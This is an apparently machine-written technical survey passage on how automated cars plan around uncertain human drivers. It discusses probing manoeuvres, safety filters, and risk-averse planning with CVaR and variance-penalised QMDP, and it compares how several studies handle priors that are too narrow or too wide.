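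| Planner | One other road user (s) | Three other road users (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Tree without probing | 0.18 | 1.37 |
| Explicit probing | 0.48 | 4.17 |
| Implicit probing | 0.48 | 4.03 |
| Equilibrium-inferring | 1.92 | 19.3 |

With three other road users, the implicit planner took about 20 times as long to plan a step as the step lasted. The planner with several branching times was also too slow to run in real time in its test, taking 0.46 s to plan each 0.2 s step.

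A planner can save computing time by probing only when it matters. Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among the worst-case planner, the tree with a reacting car and the implicit planner. The network chose the implicit planner in only 1.4% of steps and reached almost the same cost as using it at every step, 72 instead of 69. Computing took 0.31 s on average, which is still longer than the 0.05 s step in their simulation.

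Faster solvers and coarser decisions also reduce planning time. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) solves contingency games in real time with an approximate method, tested in a driving simulation and on robots. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses whole manoeuvres as actions, such as following the lane for 2 s or changing lanes over 4 s, so a 9 s plan contains only a few decisions. Its planner updates the belief within the search tree and replans ten times a second. On a difficult set of scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, it scored 81.3, against 76.1 for the best rival. However, its search extends DESPOT, which can behave much like QMDP, so the score does not show that the car benefited from gathering information.

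### When people do not react as predicted

A probe is informative only if the planner knows how each type of driver would respond. Hu and Fisac generated their simulated drivers with the same game-solving method that their planner used to predict them, and Qi and colleagues simulated exactly the two driver types in their planner's belief. Neither study shows what happens when the planner's model of driver reactions is wrong.

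Real drivers may not react to the probes that these planners favour. In the merging example from Qi and colleagues, the car briefly speeds up to see whether the other driver yields, and the car in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) does the same. *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* tested brief speed changes in a driving simulator on 19 people deciding whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car. Their decisions changed when the car briefly slowed down, but not when it briefly sped up. The study was small and did not test merging, but its result is a reason to measure drivers' reactions before relying on them.

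Suppose that a planner speeds up to probe how another driver reacts. It expects 90% of cautious drivers and 10% of aggressive ones to yield, and considers both types equally likely. If a cautious driver does not notice the probe and carries on, the planner becomes 90% sure that they are aggressive and merges behind them, missing a chance to merge in front. If an aggressive driver happens to slow down at that moment for a vehicle ahead, the planner becomes 90% sure that they are cautious and merges in front of them. This second mistake is more dangerous, and without the probe the planner might have waited.

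The probe may also change the driver's willingness to cooperate. Someone who was going to make room may decide not to after a car drifts towards their lane. Hu and Fisac leave the effect of the car's decisions on people's hidden state to future work.

### Testing people who have not agreed to it

Every probe experiments on another road user, and the planner's objective may not include the effect on that person. Hu and Fisac's planner optimises the car's own performance, though they suggest that it could also consider other people's interests. Under the reward in the lane-change studies, a probe that made the follower brake at 3.9 m/s² would go unpenalised, and the car could repeat it with every driver it met. An engineer could penalise all the braking the car causes, so that it would probe only when the information was worth the disturbance.

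Not probing also affects other people. In the merge example, drifting gently towards the lane line could have kept the car from running out of road and cutting into the small gap. The case for probing is weaker with a pedestrian who may step into the road, because a test that goes wrong could injure them.

A safety filter, which overrides the planner when a collision is imminent, can limit the physical risk of probing. Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, added one to Hu and Fisac's method and tested it with one-tenth-scale model cars. The test car had to overtake another car that would make way if the test car came close enough. A planner that probed without accounting for the filter overtook aggressively and caused near misses in which the filter had to intervene. One that anticipated the filter but did not probe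 was too cautious and failed to overtake. The planner that did both overtook without these problems, although the comparison shows only one trial of each planner. Wang and colleagues instead tie probing to a risk limit that tightens when the car is unsure about the other driver.

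## Rare severe outcomes and wrong beliefs

A safety filter can stop a car just before a collision, but it does not change how the planner weighs dangerous outcomes. QMDP and POMCPOW both maximise an average over the belief. A severe outcome has little effect on that average if its probability is small, and none if the belief leaves out the driver who would cause it. Risk-averse planning gives unlikely, severe outcomes more weight, but it can't account for a driver the belief leaves out.

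### The average of the worst cases

In the 40 m merge, suppose the filter gives 95% probability to a normal driver, 4% to a timid one and 1% to a distracted one who does not brake in time. Waiting has a cost of 0.2 for lost progress. Merging has a cost of 0 ahead of the normal driver, 2 ahead of the timid one and 10 ahead of the distracted one. These numbers are invented. The expected cost of merging is 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.18, which is less than the cost of waiting, so QMDP merges.

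Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst share α of cases. For a belief with a finite number of drivers,

CVaR = minimum over w of [w + (1/α) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, Xᵢ − w)],

where Xᵢ is the cost with driver i and pᵢ is that driver's probability. The best w is the cost at which the worst cases begin. With α = 0.02, w = 2 gives 2 + 0.01 × 8 / 0.02 = 6, while w = 0 gives 9 and w = 10 gives 10, so the CVaR is 6. Direct counting agrees, because the worst 2% of cases are half distracted drivers and half timid ones.

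| Share of worst cases, α | Cost of merging | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.18 | merge |
| 50% | 0.36 | wait |
| 10% | 1.8 | wait |
| 5% | 3.6 | wait |
| 2% | 6.0 | wait |
| 1% (here, the worst case) | 10.0 | wait |

An engineer could also make QMDP wait by raising the cost of hitting the distracted driver from 10 to 13. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warn that such adjustments can quickly turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. They recommend risk measures that lie between the mean and the worst case, such as CVaR. The Basel Committee on banking regulation made a similar choice in 2014, when it replaced a simpler measure of market risk with CVaR.

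CVaR can also account for uncertainty in the probabilities. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (Zhang, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) uses it because the probabilities from motion predictors are often inaccurate. In this formulation, CVaR is a plan's highest expected cost under any belief that raises no behaviour's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.5, the worst such belief doubles the timid driver's probability to 8% and the distracted driver's to 2%, so merging has an expected cost of 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.36, as in the table. A planner that uses CVaR is therefore protected if the filter has given the distracted driver half the correct probability. If the filter had given the distracted driver zero probability, CVaR would leave it at zero.

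Applying CVaR to QMDP's values also changes how long the car waits for information. In the earlier stalemate, the car kept holding because QMDP's values assumed it would learn the driver's type and could then cut in ahead of a normal driver. With α = 0.3 and a 30% chance of a timid driver, CVaR counts only the timid case. The car then takes the larger gap at once, because holding uses up road and is worth slightly less. It still does not edge over to test the driver, although that was the best option on average.

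### QMDP with a penalty for variance

Naghshvar, Sadek and Wiggers (2018), in *Risk-averse Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving under Uncertainty*, built a risk-averse version of QMDP for driving. Their rule uses the variance instead of CVaR:

action = the a that maximises (mean of Q_MDP(s, a) − k · variance of Q_MDP(s, a)),

where the mean and variance run over the belief and k sets the aversion to risk. With k = 0 this is ordinary QMDP.

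The planner evaluates a few chosen states instead of many random ones. For a noisy speed measurement, it uses the measured speed, one higher speed and one lower speed, weighted to preserve the mean and variance. It runs a separate tree search for each state, so a rare but critical possibility always gets some computation.

Standard tree search spends few simulations on actions that look bad, which is fine when the planner only needs the best action for one state. QMDP also needs accurate values for the bad actions, because an action that is bad in one state may be good in another. Naghshvar and colleagues therefore made the search divide its simulations more evenly among all the first actions.

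In one simulation, a stationary object lay 400 m ahead, and the car had a 10% chance of detecting it at the edge of its sensor range. The planner considered two possibilities at that edge, an object with a weight of 0.1 and a clear road with a weight of 0.9. With a range of 60 m, the results were:

| Risk aversion k | Average speed (m/s) | Safe distance to a stationary object (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary QMDP) | 23.2 | 75.9 |
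| 0.01 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.9 | 52.0 |

Ordinary QMDP drove too fast for its sensors. Adding a small variance penalty lowered the speed by 4 m/s and brought the safe distance within sensor range. The setting is artificial, but it shows that a planner that optimizes an average can choose an action with a 10% chance of a serious problem.

The other simulation was of a highway ramp where trees or a slope made the first measurements of a merging car's speed unreliable. Naghshvar and colleagues report one run in which those measurements were too low. A planner that treated them as accurate sped up to pass the merging car, then braked hard a few seconds later once the error became apparent, leaving 15.8 m between the cars at the merge point. The risk-averse planner left 30.7 m, about the same as a planner with perfect measurements. They did not test ordinary QMDP on the ramp, so the run does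 not show how much of the benefit came from averaging and how much from the variance penalty.

Variance is a questionable measure of risk because it also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes. Suppose one action is always worth 0.8, and another is worth 0.8 or 2 with equal probability. The second action is never worse, but its mean is 1.4 and its variance 0.36, so with k = 2 it scores 1.4 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.68 and the planner rejects it. Majumdar and Pavone's first requirement for a risk measure is that an option must not count as riskier than another if it is at least as good in every possible outcome. The variance penalty violates this requirement, but CVaR meets it.

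### Three places to apply CVaR in a plan

A plan has many steps, and a planner can apply CVaR to different parts of it. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, distinguish three versions:

| Version | What CVaR covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The total cost of the whole trip | The planner has to track the full distribution of total costs |
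| Iterated | The next belief, at every step | Error bounds grow by a factor of 1/α per step |
| Immediate cost | The possible current states, at every step | It does not cover the risk of an unlucky sequence of events |

With α = 0.05, the factor in the iterated version's guarantee is 20 per step, or 8,000 after three steps, but performance can be much better than the guarantee. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts POMCPOW and two other planners to the iterated version. The adapted planners had lower tail risk than the originals on benchmark problems.

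Pariente and Indelman propose the immediate-cost version. It fits the hidden-driver problem well because it treats uncertainty about the present state as the source of risk. An engineer only has to change how an existing planner computes the cost of a step. The factor of 1/α also enters the error bound once instead of multiplying at every step.

But it can exaggerate risk when the hidden state persists. Suppose a manoeuvre costs 2 with the most timid 5% of drivers in one step and 2 with the most aggressive 5% in the next, and the belief does not change between the steps. With α = 0.05, the planner counts 2 for each step, a total of 4. No driver is both timid and aggressive, so the manoeuvre never costs more than 2. The no-learning planner overcounts for a similar reason when it redraws the drivers at every step.

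### A safety margin that shrinks as the car learns

Wang and colleagues apply CVaR to distance instead of cost. Their controller describes the other driver with a single hidden number and keeps a bell-shaped belief about it. The belief also gives a mean and a standard deviation for the safety margin, which measures how far the two vehicles are from a collision. Small margins are the bad cases, so CVaR is the average of the smallest ones. With α = 0.05, it is

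CVaR = mean margin − 2.06 × standard deviation.

The controller requires this value to be at least a fixed distance plus κ times the variance of the hidden number. In an invented example, the fixed distance and κ are both 1 m. If the margin has a mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 2 m, its CVaR is 1.9 m. If the hidden number has a variance of 1, the controller requires 2 m, so it holds back. If the car learns more, and the margin's standard deviation falls to 1 m and the hidden number's variance to 0.25, the CVaR rises to 3.9 m and the requirement falls to 1.25 m. The same mean margin of 6 m is now acceptable. A separate term in the objective rewards actions that reduce the variance, so the controller also probes.

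The experiments compared the full controller with three reduced versions in 2,880 simulated runs of lane merges and intersections without traffic lights. The runs varied in the uncertainty about the driver, the sensing quality, the level α and the driver's aggressiveness.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 |
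| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 |
| Full method | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 |

The fixed margin nearly eliminated collisions but made the car almost 3 s slower than the certainty-equivalent version. It also left the car with the least information about the other driver at the end of a run. The full method recovered most of the lost time, with a slightly higher collision rate than the fixed margin. If each controller drove all 2,880 runs, the full method had about 26 collisions and the fixed margin about 14, a difference barely small enough to be due to chance.

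Wang and colleagues also compared the full method with four planners from other research, running each 500 times per scenario. One used CVaR but did not model the driver's hidden characteristic. It collided in 3.2% of merges, against 1.2% for the full method. Another learned about the driver but had no CVaR limit. It collided in 1.4% of merges, one more collision in 500 runs than the full method, and finished about half a second sooner. In these tests, learning about the driver seems to have mattered more than how the planner measured risk.

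All the tests were two-vehicle simulations that assumed the other driver's characteristic stayed stable during each encounter. In the merges, the full method took 0.32 s to compute a 0.1 s step. The comparison did not include a QMDP planner, so the study does not show how much a CVaR limit adds to averaging over the belief.

### Drivers outside the assumed range

A CVaR limit of 5% refers to 5% of the belief, which may not be 5% of real drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested planning with wrong assumptions about the driver population.

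One test measured how QMDP and POMCPOW planners perform when they assume the wrong correlation between driver parameters. Some planners assumed that the eight parameters were independent and others that a single number determined all of them, while the correlation in the simulated traffic ranged from none to full. Performance did not drop abruptly in any of the mismatched cases. Assuming full correlation gave an advantage when the traffic was fully correlated.

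This robustness is a little surprising, because a planner that assumes full correlation becomes confident about a driver's time gap after observing only their speed. A wrong correlation may do little harm because it changes only the combinations of values, and each parameter still lies in the range that the planner assumes.

The other test varied the true range of each parameter from 0.2 to 2 times the standard width, around the same midpoint, while the planner always assumed the standard range, from the timid to the aggressive value. At twice the standard width, true time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 s instead of 1 to 2 s, so a quarter of drivers wanted a longer gap than any driver in the planner's model.

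When the true range was narrower than assumed, all the planners did better than in standard traffic and lost little by assuming too much variety. When it was wider, they did significantly worse and fell further behind the omniscient planner. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend assuming a range wider than the true one.

Bayes' rule explains much of this. Observation can gradually rule out types of driver that the prior wrongly includes, but it cannot add types that the prior leaves out, because their probability starts at zero and multiplying it by the likelihood of new evidence keeps it there. For example, if the prior includes only drivers who want a gap of 2 s or less, the filter's estimate will never reach 2.5 s, however long the car follows someone who wants that gap.

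### How much a wide prior costs

Widening the prior does not help a mean-state planner that knows nothing about the follower. In these tests the prior widens equally in both directions, so its mean stays the same and the planner still accepts the 36.4 m gap from the earlier merge example.

QMDP does respond, and it can respond too much. In that example, one number set all of a driver's parameters, and waiting was worth 0.8. Doubling the range of that number gives these smallest acceptable gaps:

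| Safety weight λ | Standard prior (m) | Doubled prior (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 43.6 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 72.5 |

The simulated road ends 50 m behind the car, so at weights of 2 and above, QMDP would not move in ahead of any visible follower closing at 2 m/s if it had no other information about that driver. The most timid drivers in the doubled range are comfortable braking at only about 0.1 m/s², and such drivers hardly exist. Adding a CVaR limit would make the decision depend mainly on them.

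The results of the 2020 study do not rule this out. Its planners kept the standard prior while the traffic became more or less varied. The study did not test a planner with a wider prior in standard traffic, which would test the advice directly. Observation would not quickly remove the extra caution, because a cruising follower reveals little about their time gap.

Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, cites several studies in which human drivers hit automated cars from behind disproportionately often, and suggests that abrupt, over-cautious braking contributes to this. He also simulated a planner that assumed the worst behaviour from a range of drivers. When it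 tried to enter a freeway in dense traffic, it was passive and still had collisions, which he attributes partly to its inaccurate predictions.

A sensible prior would therefore be somewhat wider than the recorded population but taper off at the extremes. The filter could then still identify an unusual driver, but such drivers would not determine the plan at every merge. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's prior is uniform, so widening it gives the most extreme drivers as much weight as ordinary ones.

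### Drivers who always brake in time

Sunberg and Kochenderfer left collisions out of their simulator partly because, they argue, a real car would probably have a separate low-level system to prevent crashes. But that system would control only the automated car, so it could not make a distracted driver behind it brake.

Without collisions, the study could not have tested whether averaging accepts too many rare disasters. The penalty for hard braking is either 0 or λ, so the worst cases are no more severe than the ordinary bad ones. If the probability p of a penalty is no greater than α, then

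CVaR = λ · p / α,

which is the expected penalty with a safety weight of λ/α. For a single merge, CVaR with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 therefore gives the same decision as ordinary QMDP with λ = 5. CVaR would differ more usefully from a higher weight in a simulator where some drivers react late and outcomes range from mild braking to a crash.

The simulated drivers also keep the same style for the whole trip, and the filter relies on this. A real driver may become impatient after being held up, or stop paying attention. Evidence from the last minute can then be out of date. Sunberg and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their model leaves out drivers' changing intentions, and suggest that planning for those would be even more powerful.

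Bernhard's simulations relax this assumption. Each driver follows the IDM, but with five parameters that change every 0.2 s within a range specific to that driver. His planner allows only the time gap to vary and fixes the other four. When he let the desired speed vary instead, the planner came too close to other cars nearly twice as often on the freeway entrance. Letting both vary did not help, because the planner had to spread the same number of hypotheses over more combinations.

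He also had the planner update its belief by adding up recent probabilities instead of multiplying them, as Bayes' rule does. With multiplication, a single unexpected observation can nearly eliminate a correct hypothesis. In preliminary experiments with two hypotheses, "yield" and "do not yield", the probabilities of both sometimes fell to zero. Adding avoids this and lets the belief follow a driver whose behaviour changes.

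Bernhard controls risk by limiting the share of time the car may spend closer to others than a safe distance. With a limit of 10%, the freeway and left-turn tests had no collisions. Each setting had only 200 simulated trips, so the true collision rate could still have been as high as about 1.5%. Collisions occurred again at limits of 20% or more. On the freeway entrance, a version of the planner that knew the other drivers' true behaviour had no collisions at any limit, so the collisions there came from wrong predictions. Keeping a safe distance had protected against errors in the driver model, and a looser limit removed that protection.

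*Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies QMDP to a belief over other road users' future paths instead of fixed driving styles. The belief comes from a neural network trained to predict several possible paths for each road user. The planner then chooses among nine manoeuvres of 2 s each, looking 8 s ahead. The network can learn reactions that the IDM lacks, such as a driver closing a gap before the car has moved. But QMDP still relies on the probabilities that the network assigns, so if the network gives no probability to a path that another driver then takes, neither averaging nor CVaR can account for it.
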